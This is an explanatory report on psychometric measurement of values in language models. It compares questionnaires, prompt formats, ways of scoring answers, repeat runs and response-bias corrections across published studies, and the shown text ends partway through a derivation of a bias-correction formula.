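# How the choice of measuring instrument affects the values measured in language models

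## Values, questionnaires and probes

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. Such models now run in chatbots and search engines and have begun to appear in medicine and education. Researchers have started to ask what values the models' text expresses, for example how much weight a model gives to helping people compared with security or independence. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reviews this work, which borrows its methods from psychometrics, the science of measuring psychological traits in people.

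Two ways of measuring a model's values can give different results. Suppose a model rates caring for others far above personal success on a questionnaire, but recommends the ambitious course in most of a series of workplace dilemmas. Both results could be correct, because the questionnaire measures how the model describes itself and the dilemmas measure what it recommends in situations of that kind. Neither result is direct evidence of how the model would treat patients in a hospital.

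In this report, an instrument is the whole measuring procedure: the items, the prompt wording, the answer format and the scoring rule. A value profile is the relative importance that a person or model gives to each value in a fixed list, as measured by one instrument. Changing any part of the instrument can change the profile.

None of this requires a view on whether a model has an inner life. A construct is the property an instrument is meant to measure. When Ye and colleagues apply the term to a model, they mean a systematic pattern in its responses and make no claim about a psychological state behind it. They leave open whether a word like "benevolence" refers to the same pattern in a model as in a person, a question they call construct equivalence.

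### Schwartz's ten values

The most widely used list of values comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. In *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (2023), he defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, differ in importance and serve as guiding principles in people's lives. He derives ten values from three requirements he considers universal: the biological needs of individuals, coordination with other people, and the survival and welfare of groups.

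| Value | Central goal | Wider group |
|---|---|---|
| Universalism | Understanding, tolerance and protection for all people and for nature | Self-transcendence |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people one often has contact with | Self-transcendence |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion | Conservation |
| Conformity | Restraint of actions that would upset others or break social norms | Conservation |
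| Security | Safety and stability of society, relationships and self | Conservation |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Personal success by the standards of one's society | Self-enhancement |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Self-enhancement and openness to change |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Openness to change |
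| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Openness to change |

The rows follow the order of the values around a circle, so the last row joins the first. Neighbouring values are compatible, so someone who seeks personal success will often gain status as well. Values on opposite sides conflict, since pursuing success tends to get in the way of helping others. Tradition and conformity share one segment of the circle. Schwartz reports that this arrangement appears in samples from 67 countries.

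The circle also implies that an attitude that correlates with one value should correlate fairly well with that value's neighbours, less well with values further round, and least well, or negatively, with those opposite. Readiness to adopt new practices, for instance, rises with stimulation, hedonism and self-direction and falls with conformity, tradition and security. If scores from a group of models showed no such pattern, that would be a reason to doubt that the items measure the same things in models as in people.

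Schwartz built two main questionnaires on the theory. In the Schwartz Value Survey (SVS), respondents read abstract terms such as "equality" or "wealth", each with a short gloss. They first pick the values that matter most and least to them, then rate the rest on a scale from -1 (opposed to my values) to 7 (of supreme importance). The Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) replaces the abstract terms with short descriptions of people. One self-direction item describes a woman who cares about having new ideas and likes to do things her own way. Respondents say how much each person is like them, choosing among six answers from "very much like me" to "not like me at all".

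The six answers count as 6 down to 1, so "like me" is worth 5. If a respondent answers "like me" to one of the two self-direction portraits and "somewhat like me" (4) to the other, her score for self-direction is the average, 4.5. In the 21-item version (PVQ-21), nine of the values have two items each and universalism has three. There is also a 40-item version, the PVQ-40. *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) describes both, along with a revised questionnaire that can split the same circle into 19 narrower values. The portraits rest on the assumption that people who have never put their values into words can still recognise them in somebody else.

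Both are validated questionnaires, which means that researchers have tested their reliability and meaning on human samples. Many instruments for models are ad hoc probes, which are questions, choices or scenarios that researchers wrote for one study of models and did not test on people in this way.

### What the model has to do

Ye and colleagues sort test formats into structured and unstructured. A finer division, by the task the model performs, is more useful for comparing instruments. Suppose an engineer needs the evening to finish a piece of work that would earn her a promotion, and a colleague asks her for urgent help. Researchers could build an instrument around this situation in four ways.

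- **Self-rating.** The model says how much it resembles a person who puts helping colleagues first. The PVQ works like this.
- **Choice.** The model picks one of two courses for the engineer: finish the work, or help.
- **Free text.** The model writes advice to the engineer in its own words, and a scorer (a program or another model) labels the values the advice expresses.
- **Generation probability.** Researchers write two replies beforehand, one for each course, and compute how likely the model is to produce each.

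At every step, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or word fragment), given the text so far. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a reply gives the probability of the whole reply. For example, a reply whose three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has a probability of 0.36. This multiplication makes long replies less probable than short ones, so a fair comparison has to account for length.

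Each task supports a different claim. A self-rating is evidence of how a model describes itself. A choice shows which of two options the model picks in that situation, and inferring a value from it takes a further step. Schwartz warns against this inference in human surveys, because several values may lie behind one opinion. He cites work by Clarke and colleagues on a four-item measure of "materialist" priorities. When they replaced the item on fighting rising prices with one on creating more jobs, the number of people classed as materialists changed substantially, and the direction of the change depended on whether unemployment or inflation was the pressing problem at the time. The respondents' deeper values had presumably not changed. Scenarios given to models are open to the same objection, because their details may drive the choice.

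Free-text answers are closer to ordinary use because the model generates the considerations itself, but the scorer becomes part of the instrument, and its mistakes affect the measured values. Generation probabilities require no scorer or explicit self-description, but they compare only the replies that the researchers wrote, and in practice the model might generate something quite different from either.

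The two divisions are independent. A self-rating with new items can be an ad hoc probe, and a realistic scenario can have been validated on people.

### Reliability, validity and the test of two methods

Reliability is how closely repeated or parallel measurements agree. Validity is how well a score supports a given interpretation. A measurement can be reliable without being valid. For example, a model with a response bias so strong that it always picks the first option will give the same answers on every run, but those answers will carry no information about values.

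Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, treat reliability and validity as regions on one continuum. Reliability is agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait by methods as similar as possible, and validity is agreement between attempts using methods as different as possible. Running the same prompt twice on a model is at the reliability end. Rewording the question is slightly closer to validity, and comparing the model's questionnaire answers with the advice it writes is much closer.

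Their central idea is that every test is a trait-method unit. A score reflects partly the thing the researcher is after and partly the procedure, and a single score offers no way to tell how much of each. The remedy is to measure several traits by several methods and to correlate everything with everything. Suppose researchers measure benevolence and universalism in a large group of models, each by questionnaire and by dilemmas. Campbell and Fiske would then check four things:

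1. Benevolence by questionnaire correlates with benevolence by dilemmas, clearly above zero.
2. That correlation is higher than the one between benevolence by questionnaire and universalism by dilemmas, which share neither trait nor method.
3. It is also higher than the correlation between benevolence and universalism when both come from the questionnaire.
4. The pattern of relations among the traits is the same within each method and between methods. (This needs at least three traits to be informative.)

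The first requirement concerns convergent validity, which is whether different methods agree when they measure the same trait. The others concern discriminant validity, which is whether a measure distinguishes its trait from other traits. If a measure of benevolence correlates with a measure of universalism as strongly as with other measures of benevolence, it has not isolated benevolence.

Measures of human traits fail these checks more often than one might expect. Campbell and Fiske use data that Kelley and Krey published in 1934, in which schoolchildren rated their peers on traits such as courtesy and honesty and also took a word-association test for the same traits. In the peer ratings, courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74. The word-association measure of courtesy correlated at only 0.13 with peer ratings of courtesy, about the same as its correlation with peer ratings of honesty (0.14).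 The raters probably formed a general impression of each child and rated every trait to match it, but anyone who had only the peer ratings would have concluded that courteous children are honest.

The third requirement is the hardest to meet, and Campbell and Fiske thought that failing it was probably typical of research on individual differences. They also caution that whether a habit of answering counts as error depends on the researcher's purpose, which applies well to models. A tendency to agree with everything distorts a measure of benevolence, but a researcher studying agreeableness towards users would want to measure that tendency.

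The test is difficult to apply to models because it correlates scores across respondents and so needs many of them. A sample of two hundred models may include many closely related ones trained on the same data, so it may contain fewer independent respondents than a sample of two hundred students. A researcher with a single model has only one score per value and instrument, and so cannot compute a correlation across respondents.

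### Comparing two profiles

A researcher can compare a single model's two profiles to see whether the same values rank high and low in both. This involves two operations, centring and rank correlation.

Centring means subtracting a respondent's average answer from each value score, so that only relative priorities remain. Schwartz recommends a correction of this kind because some people call nearly everything important and others keep to the middle of the scale, and because, in his theory, trade-offs between values guide action. Here are two invented models and four of the values:

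| | Benevolence | Self-direction | Security | Power | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, raw | 6 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 4.5 |
| Model B, raw | 5 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 3.5 |
| Either model, centred | +1.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | -2.5 | 0 |

The two profiles are identical after centring, although the raw scores make model A look more benevolent, more independent and also keener on power. A model that answered "very much like me" to every portrait would get zeros throughout, which is right, because such answers express no priorities.

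Centred scores always sum to zero, so a higher rating for one value lowers the centred scores of all the others, even if the answers on those did not change. Centring also removes the absolute level of the scores, so if one model really did give less weight to every value, centring would hide it.

Rank correlation, or Spearman's coefficient, measures how well two orderings agree, from -1 (reversed) to 1 (identical). For *n* values without ties it is

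ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where *d* is the difference between a value's two ranks. Let one instrument put four values in the order 1, 2, 3, 4 and another give the same values ranks 2, 1, 3, 4. The differences are 1, 1, 0 and 0, their squares sum to 2, and ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

A random order would show agreement this strong one time in six, because four values have only 24 possible orders and four of these reach 0.8 or higher.

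Correlations across ten values are more precise than correlations across fewer, but still less precise than the decimal places in published tables might suggest. For example, an observed correlation of 0.31 across ten values has a 95% interval from about -0.40 to 0.79, so it is compatible with a moderately reversed order, no relation or close agreement. This interval comes from Fisher's standard approximation, which transforms the coefficient ρ to ½ ln((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)), here 0.32, and gives the result a standard error of 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of values, here 0.38. The limits lie 1.96 standard errors on either side and are then transformed back to correlations. By the same calculation, an observed coefficient has to exceed about 0.63 before the interval excludes zero.

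The interval is rough because it treats the ten values as independent draws, and neighbouring values on the circle are hardly independent. Running the prompt a thousand times makes each value's score more stable, but the coefficient is still calculated from only ten values. Finding similar coefficients in many models is better evidence, to the extent that the models really differ from each other.

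### How well human instruments agree

A low correlation between two instruments on a model is hard to interpret without knowing how well such instruments correlate in people. The closest human comparison is between Schwartz's own questionnaires, the PVQ and the SVS. Schwartz, Melech and colleagues (2001), in *Extending the cross-cultural validity of the theory of basic human values*, gave both to 200 Israeli students and concluded that the ten values had convergent and discriminant validity. Schwartz reports correlations for an Israeli student sample, apparently the same one, and test-retest results for the PVQ from students in Israel and Germany. The last two columns below rank the values by the Israeli students' average scores, with 1 as the most important.

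| Value | Agreement, SVS and PVQ | PVQ retest, Israel, two weeks | PVQ retest, Germany, six weeks | Rank in SVS | Rank in PVQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 6 | 5 |
| Benevolence | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 2 | 1 |
| Tradition | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 10 | 10 |
| Conformity | 0.44 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 8 | 8 |
| Security | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 4 | 3 |
| Power | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 9 | 9 |
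| Achievement | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 3 | 6 |
| Hedonism | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.65 | 5 | 4 |
| Stimulation | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 7 | 7 |
| Self-direction | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 1 | 2 |

The first column compares students with one another, showing whether those who score high on power, for example, in one questionnaire also score high on it in the other. The correlations, which allow for differences in how people use the scale, range from 0.44 to 0.70, with a median of 0.55. The two questionnaires thus share about 30% of their variance on a typical value, although they have the same author, are based on the same theory and both rely on self-report. Retest correlations are mostly higher, as expected from Campbell and Fiske's continuum.

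Each value correlates more strongly with itself across the two questionnaires than with any different value in the other questionnaire, so the second of Campbell and Fiske's requirements is met. The margin is sometimes small. For example, the two measures of hedonism correlate at 0.50, while stimulation in the PVQ correlates with hedonism in the SVS at 0.49. The third requirement can't be checked from the published table, which omits the correlations among different values within each questionnaire. Schwartz states that the full matrix showed a minor influence of method.

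Agreement is less than perfect partly because the scales are short. Alpha, the usual index of internal reliability, reflects how closely the items for one value correlate, and in this sample it was as low as 0.37 for tradition in the PVQ. Schwartz answers that he chose the items to cover different aspects of a value (wealth and authority for power, for instance), so he did not expect them to correlate closely. The retest correlation of 0.81 for tradition is some evidence for this explanation.

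The two rank columns show a different kind of agreement, between average profiles, and it is much stronger. Schwartz reports correlations between the average scores of 0.95 for the Israeli students, 0.99 for a German student sample and 0.83 in Italy, where different people answered the two questionnaires a year apart. Spearman's coefficient for the ranks in the table is 0.92, with a rough interval from 0.67 to 0.98. The only sizeable disagreement is over achievement, which ranks third in the SVS and sixth in the PVQ.

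The 0.95 needs qualifying before it is used as a standard for a model, because averaging over many students removes most of the individual noise and because people everywhere have broadly similar priorities. *The perception of family city and country values is often biased* (2018) recounts earlier research in more than 56 countries that found benevolence at the top, followed by self-direction and universalism, with stimulation, tradition and power at the bottom. Two strangers' profiles will therefore tend to correlate, and so may those of two unrelated models that had similar training. A more telling comparison is whether a model's questionnaire profile matches its own choices better than it matches another model's. The nearest human counterpart to a single model would be the correlation between one person's two profiles, and neither the 0.55 nor the 0.95 is that figure.

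Values questionnaires also have weaknesses when used with people. Saris, Knoppen and Schwartz note in *Operationalizing the Theory of Human Values* that early factor analyses of the short PVQ in the European Social Survey, a large cross-national poll, pointed to low discriminant validity among the ten values. Schwartz reports that all ten were distinct in 79% of the samples for the PVQ-21, 44% for the PVQ-40 and 30% for the SVS. The PVQ-21 samples were much larger and came from richer countries, which both help to separate the values, so the differences do not show that the shortest questionnaire is the best. Still, a study of models that fails to separate, say, conformity from tradition has a problem that also occurs in studies of people.

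A person's values can also be measured by asking other people to rate them. In *A comparison of self-other agreement in personal values versus the Big Five*, Dobewall, Aavik and colleagues compared people's ratings of their own values with ratings by others. The median correlation was 0.47 for the four broader groups of values and 0.51 for personality traits. This level of agreement is perhaps the fairest human benchmark for how closely a model's reports about itself match what a scorer reads in its text.

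The link from values to behaviour is even looser, and it varies by value. Bardi and Schwartz (2003), in *Values and Behavior*, found over three studies that stimulation and tradition relate strongly to the everyday behaviours that express them. Hedonism, power, universalism and self-direction relate moderately, while security, conformity, achievement and benevolence relate only marginally. Their findings suggest that this is partly due to social norms. Where everybody is under pressure to be helpful, people who care little about benevolence also help, so benevolence, the value people rank highest, is a poor predictor of who helps.

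The measured relation between values and behaviour depends heavily on how researchers learn about the behaviour. In Schwartz's figures, Israeli economics students scored 3.54 on power, against 2.66 for humanities students, and a student's subject is a matter of fact. Alcohol use in a South African sample of 3,210 was self-reported, and even so it correlated at only 0.12 with hedonism and -0.18 with tradition. *Are value–behavior relations stronger than previously thought?*, by Lee, Bardi and colleagues, describes the usual finding as weak to moderate and argues that the relation is stronger among people to whom the value matters more. It also used self-reported behaviour. When the same person reports both the values and the behaviour, that person's habits in answering questions can affect both reports and raise the correlation, which is the method effect that Campbell and Fiske described.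 With a language model, researchers can record the behaviour itself.

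## One questionnaire, different prompts and ways of reading the answer

A researcher who has settled on a questionnaire must still choose a prompt, an answer format and a rule for turning the model's output into a score. In *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025) varied these choices and kept the questions the same. They used 206 multiple-choice questions from the World Values Survey, an international poll on subjects such as religion, trust and migration. The models they tested were openly available and had between 3 and 72 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

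### From one question to a score

Shen and colleagues compared three ways of reading a model's answer to a multiple-choice question, such as how important family is in one's life, with four options from "A. Very important" to "D. Not at all important".

With token likelihood, the researcher keeps only the probabilities that the model gives to the option labels as the next token after the question. Suppose A ("very important") has a probability of 0.30, B 0.15, C 0.04 and D 0.01, while the other 0.50 belongs to openings such as "As" or "I". Rescaling the four labels to sum to one gives 0.60, 0.30, 0.08 and 0.02. The researcher then records a 60% probability for "very important", although half the time the model's reply would have begun with something other than a label.

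Sequence perplexity uses the whole answer, for example "A. Very important", instead of the label alone. If the answer has *n* tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, its perplexity is

ppl = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

Perplexity is low when the model assigns high probability to the answer's tokens. The exponent averages over the tokens, so a long option does not score lower just for its length. The researcher takes 1/ppl for each option and rescales the results to sum to one.

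With text generation, the model writes a reply and a program searches it for a valid option. Shen and colleagues sampled ten replies per question at a temperature of 1.0, drawing tokens in proportion to the model's own probabilities, and counted how often each option came up. This method is closest to what a user sees, but it is coarse because an option with a 10% probability never appears in about 35% of sets of ten. They counted a reply with no valid option as one vote split equally among all the options, so a model that refused ten times would look the same as one that chose each option equally often.

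### What a change of prompt does

The group varied the prompt and the answer labels without changing the meaning of the question. They used three prompt styles: a plain instruction, the same instruction with the model's reply already started ("Certainly! I would select option"), and a version with a solved example about which animal lives in water. They also reversed the labels, so that "very important" became D, and replaced the letters with other labels such as digits.

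They measured the effect in two ways. The mismatch rate is the share of questions on which the top option changes. The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares the whole distributions and, when computed in bits, runs from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they have no overlap. If the top option drops from 90% to 60% but stays on top, the divergence rises and the mismatch rate does not change.

The results from all three ways of reading the answer changed considerably under these perturbations, though less in larger models. Sequence perplexity was the most stable overall, with the lowest divergence between prompt styles for every model and a lower mismatch rate for three of them (Bloomz, Falcon and Mistral). Neither text generation nor token likelihood was consistently more stable than the other across prompt styles, but text generation was less affected by changes of label in the Llama and Qwen families.

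Part of the advantage of sequence perplexity may be arithmetical. Imagine two options of three tokens each, where the labels have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1 and the remaining tokens have 0.8 and 0.9 in both. Now let a new prompt swap the two label probabilities, so that the preference reverses completely:

| Reading | Shares before | Shares after | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token likelihood | 0.83 and 0.17 | 0.17 and 0.83 | 0.35 |
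| Sequence perplexity | 0.63 and 0.37 | 0.37 and 0.63 | 0.05 |

Both readings register a changed answer, but the easily predicted later tokens bring the sequence shares closer together and shrink the divergence to a seventh. This does not affect the mismatch rate, on which sequence perplexity led less consistently.

Many models treat "A" and "A" with a space before it as different tokens, and some put most of their probability on the one with the space. Reading the probability of one token instead of the other could change the answer to more than half of the questions. Averaging over the three prompt styles did not remove the effect of the answer labels. Models that were sensitive to prompt style also tended to be sensitive to labels. The correlation between the two mismatch rates across models was between 0.65 and 0.93, depending on how the answer was read.

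Stability alone is a poor reason to prefer one way of reading the answers, so Shen and colleagues also tested whether the measured values respond to relevant information and relate to anything else. When the prompt named a country, the answers generally moved closer to those of people surveyed there. In most models, answers read from token likelihoods moved most, while those read from generated text hardly moved in Falcon, Mistral and some larger models.

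For the second test, GPT-4-turbo wrote everyday scenarios for each survey question, each with two actions that reflect opposite answers. In one scenario for the family question, a spouse suggests taking in elderly parents, and the character either prepares a room or proposes assisted living nearby. Each model rated both actions separately, and the group correlated the ratings with the probability the model had given to the matching end of the survey scale. Most correlations were between 0.1 and 0.3. The highest were around 0.4, for generated text from two Qwen models. Some smaller models showed no significant correlation or a negative one.

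These figures compare survey answers with approval of actions, but the models did not take any of the actions themselves. Another group, Hua Shen and colleagues, studies values and chosen actions. GPT-4 checked the scenarios and the researchers did not read all of them, so the match may be weak partly because some actions do not express the value they stand for. Probability is also an odd measure of how strongly a model favours something, since a model can give nearly all its probability to the answer that family is "rather important".

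### Conversations and characters

A prompt can also include an earlier conversation. Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024), in *Stick to your Role!*, gave the 40-item PVQ to 21 models after short exchanges on unrelated topics: grammar, a joke, a poem, history and chess. A second copy of the model played a human user. After three messages, the researchers inserted one questionnaire item as the user's next message, separately for each item so that no answer could influence another. In some runs the model spoke as itself, and in others it played one of 60 Tolkien characters or 50 real people.

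They calculated two kinds of stability. Rank-order stability compares many respondents on one value, and is high if, for example, the characters who score highest on benevolence after a chat about chess also do so after a chat about poetry. Within-model stability, which psychologists call ipsative, is high if one respondent ranks the ten values in the same order from topic to topic.

A model can have high within-model stability but low rank-order stability. Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, the most stable model, reached a within-model stability of 0.84 when it played no character, but its rank-order stability was only 0.43 for the fictional characters and 0.50 for the real people. When the conversations grew from 3 to 43 messages, rank-order stability for the fictional characters fell to about 0.16, while within-model stability did not fall. The characters were drifting towards one shared profile.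 Once they all have nearly the same priorities, each profile can stay stable while the order of the characters on any value is mostly noise.

For comparison, Kovač and colleagues took rank-order correlations of 0.57 and 0.66 from studies that followed people from age 10 to 12 and from 20 to 28. Every model playing characters fell below both. The comparison favours the models, since only the conversation topic changed between their tests, while the people were retested years later. For the same reason, Mixtral's within-model stability of 0.84 does not show that it is steadier than a person, even though the human within-person figures were lower, at 0.66 and 0.59. The researchers also computed within-model stability separately for each ordering of the answer options, so the 0.84 excludes any changes due to option order.

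In the donation task, each character met beggars from different fictional peoples and decided how many of ten coins to give. In the more stable models, characters who scored higher on benevolence and universalism gave more, and those who scored higher on power and achievement gave less. All of these correlations were weak. Even the correlation for benevolence in Mixtral was below 0.3.

Noise in the questionnaire scores and donations limits how strongly they can correlate, even if the characters' values and giving are closely related. The usual ceiling is the square root of the product of the two measurements' reliabilities. Mixtral's stability was 0.43 on the questionnaire and 0.31 on donations, and treating those as reliabilities gives a ceiling of about 0.37. This ceiling is rough, since each questionnaire score and donation followed the same conversation topic, which may have influenced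 both. Still, the donation task is better evidence that these characters were unstable than that their values had nothing to do with their giving. The models, which include LLaMa-2 and GPT-3.5, are also several generations old.

### A more favourable result

Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) reached a more positive conclusion in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* They used GPT-4 to generate about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics, such as euthanasia and women's rights, and compared a model's answers across paraphrases of one question, different questions on one topic, multiple-choice and open-ended versions, and translations between English, Chinese, German and Japanese. Large models were relatively consistent across all four, and at least as consistent as the 165 human participants. The models were less consistent on controversial topics.

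Their measure builds on the Jensen-Shannon divergence. For each set of answers, they find the central distribution closest to all the answers and average the distances from it. The result is 0 if the answers are identical and about 0.46 if a model switches completely between supporting and opposing something.

Such a measure shows whether answers change, but not why they stay the same. A model that gave 50% to each side of every question would be perfectly consistent. Similarly even probabilities might partly explain one of Moore and colleagues' more surprising results, that base models (trained only to continue text) are more consistent than versions with further training to answer users. Shen and colleagues also found lower divergence in most base models, but the top answer changed more often, and they inferred that these models' probabilities for the different answers were closer together.

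A habit of answering "yes" could also contribute. On uncontroversial American topics, "yes" meant support on 94% of the questions, so a model that always agreed would appear to hold a steady position. On controversial topics, "yes" meant support on only 65%, so the same model would appear to contradict itself. Psychologists expose this habit by including reverse-keyed items, on which agreement indicates less of what is being measured. Few of the uncontroversial questions were reverse-keyed.

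The comparison with people is also uneven because human participants gave a single answer, which counts as a probability of 1, whereas Moore and colleagues read the models' multiple-choice answers as probabilities. A wavering person who changes sides is therefore counted as reversing completely, while a model that moves from 55% to 45% is counted as barely changing.

Moore and colleagues disagree with Shen and colleagues less than their conclusions suggest. Moore and colleagues mainly changed the wording of questions and used several models with 34 billion parameters or more. Most of the models that Shen and colleagues tested were smaller, and some of the largest effects they found came from option labels. Both groups found that larger models were more consistent, and Moore and colleagues also found that option order biased most of their smaller models. A large model may well keep its position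 on euthanasia when the question is paraphrased. But this is little evidence about whether it ranks benevolence above security, because Moore and colleagues asked about positions on topics, and the answers do not produce a value profile.

### Repeated runs and missing answers

More recent models give very similar results when researchers repeat a questionnaire unchanged. In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) ran seven instruments five times each in Chinese and English on nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. The instruments cover personality, moral judgement and social attitudes, but do not include the PVQ. Agreement between runs was high for most models. A classifier trained on four of the runs could identify the model behind the fifth from its answers with an accuracy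 of 0.81 to 0.83, compared with 0.11 for guessing. Accuracy fell to at most 0.78 when the classifier was trained on runs in one language and tested on runs in the other.

Whole profiles repeat better than single answers. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026), three items appeared twice with identical prompts, and 70.5% of the answer pairs matched exactly. Averages over 35 items that recurred in different questionnaires correlated at 0.915 across 50 models. Random variation in single answers largely cancels in an average over 35 items, but much less would cancel in the PVQ-21, which has only two or three items per value.

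Shao and colleagues also found that 13.32% of items never produced a usable answer. This figure combines refusals, statements that an item does not apply to an AI, and replies that the program could not match to an option. The rate was 17.16% in English and 9.48% in Chinese. Of the nine models, DeepSeek-V3.2 had the highest rate, at 37.81%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest, at 1.94%. Missing answers were most common on items about extraversion, emotional stability and group loyalty, which presuppose a social or emotional life, and rare on items about dominance or harming others.

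These rates understate how often the models declined, because the researchers asked up to five times and kept the first valid answer. If a model declines an item on 60% of attempts, it will decline all five times only 8% of the time. The other 92% of the time, the researchers would record an ordinary answer even though the model usually declines. Shao and colleagues then averaged the valid items left in each dimension, so a score for DeepSeek-V3.2 may rest on far fewer items than one for Gemini. Whether to let a model abstain or force it to choose is also a decision about the instrument.

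How a study codes missing answers can reverse its conclusion about stability. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) put ten value-survey questions to twelve models under 30 different prompts. Llama 3.1-8B refused the questions on abortion and homosexuality every time, so a careless analyst would have rated its unvarying answers perfectly reliable. Nguyen and Ahmad left their reliability undefined. Shen and colleagues' rule, which gives every option an equal share, would have turned the same refusals into a perfectly stable neutral opinion.

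### Why repetition cannot correct the wording

Treat a score as the sum of three parts: the model's average over all reasonable wordings, a shift due to the particular wording, and random variation from sampling. Every repeat of one prompt draws new random variation but contains the same shift. With *P* prompts and *R* repeats of each, the error variance of the average is

σ²(wording)/P + σ²(sampling)/(P × R).

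Raising *R* reduces only the second term. Suppose that wording and sampling each have a standard deviation of half a point on the PVQ's six-point scale. A hundred repeats of one prompt leave a standard error of 0.50, almost all of it from wording. Ten repeats of each of ten prompts use the same number of queries but reduce the standard error to 0.17. The repeats of one prompt would still look more precise, because their answers would vary less. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing the brands that models recommend, makes the same distinction between repeating a query, which averages over token sampling, and using a sample of prompts, which is needed to account for variation in phrasing.

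Shao and colleagues tried a second prompt with the same meaning as the first. GPT-5.4's results changed little, and those of some other models changed more. The largest shifts were on a questionnaire about moral foundations. But the team ran the first prompt in April 2026 and the second in late June, so updates to the models may account for part of the difference.

Nguyen and Ahmad separated the two kinds of error more cleanly. They asked each question ten times with one prompt to measure sampling noise, then used their 30 prompts, which differed in tone and in how they described the respondent, to measure the effect of wording. They added the two standard deviations and divided by the spread between models. The ratio exceeded 1 for 49 of 117 combinations of model and question. In those cases, a single administration was not enough to reliably distinguish the model from the group average.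 An average over 30 prompts would be considerably more precise, provided the prompts vary independently.

One of their questions shows how much a small edit can matter. They had replaced "How important is God" with a phrase about "the role of God" to get round one model's refusal. The median ratio was 1.45 with the paraphrase and 0.95 with the survey's own wording. On other questions, rewording changed the answers often but only slightly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 departed from its reference answer on homosexuality in 25 of 29 rewordings, yet its answers had a standard deviation of only 1.23 on a ten-point scale. The study is a preprint, and it probably understates sampling noise for the commercial models, whose random settings the researchers could not fully control.

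Averaging over thirty prompts does not remove error caused by the answer format if all thirty use the same format. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats items, prompt variants and repeats as sources of random variation, which shrinks with averaging. It treats the scoring method as a fixed choice, whose effect shrinks only if researchers average over several methods. Different wordings can also shift answers in the same direction. Both the friendly and the combative tone that Nguyen and Ahmad tried moved the models, on average, towards more secular and self-expressive answers, so adding more prompts of either kind would not cancel the shift.

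The scorer can have a large effect on the results of such an analysis. Żatuchin (2026), in *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses*, decomposed the variance in the sentiment scores that an automatic classifier gave to 12,933 answers about 20 brands in eight languages. Language accounted for 26.49% of the variance and brand for 1.46%. Without the English answers, the share for language fell to 5.07%. The classifier had labelled 591 of 1,620 English answers negative, compared with 77 of 11,313 in the other languages, and English was the only one of the eight languages in its documented sentiment training. The decomposition cannot show whether the English answers were harsher or the classifier scored them differently. Brand sentiment is not a value, but a study that uses a classifier to score values in free text could have the same problem.

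The 2026 preprint *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* compares the effects of adding repeats and adding instruments. It uses a generalisability coefficient, which runs from 0 to 1 and estimates how well a model's profile would replicate with new instruments and repeats. Five instruments with five repeats each give 0.348. Doubling the repeats raises this to 0.378, while doubling the instruments raises it to 0.516 for the same number of queries. At five repeats each, reaching 0.80 would take about 38 instruments. Fitting the standard formula to these projections gives a ceiling of about 0.42 for five instruments and about 0.12 for one, regardless of the number of repeats.

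## Model and human answers to the same questionnaires

Adding instruments averages out only the errors that differ between them. If a model tends to choose high ratings on every scale, each new questionnaire will have the same error. Reverse-keyed items can detect this tendency. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) used such items to test 56 models and compared the results with those of large human samples.

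Their instruments measure personality and risk preference, not Schwartz values. Five come from a 300-item inventory of the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), with answers from 20,993 people. The other 24 are questionnaire scales and choice tasks about risk, with answers from 1,507 people. The models answered each item in a separate conversation at temperature zero, which removes random sampling.

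### Separating a trait from a habit of answering

Agreeing with "I worry about things" raises a neuroticism score, and agreeing with "I keep my cool" lowers it, so an anxious respondent should agree with the first and disagree with the second. Someone who agrees with both is probably influenced more by the response scale than by the meaning of the statements.

Meyer and colleagues write the answer to an item as

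x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε,

where *m* is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the respondent's trait level, *b* is the response bias and ε is random error. The sign *k* is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. Reversing an item therefore flips the effect of the trait but not the effect of the bias.

Over many items the random error averages out. The mean answer to the forward items is then F = θ + b, and the mean answer to the reverse-keyed items is R = 2m − θ + b. Solving the two equations gives

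θ = m + (F − R)/2 and b = (F + R)/2 − m.

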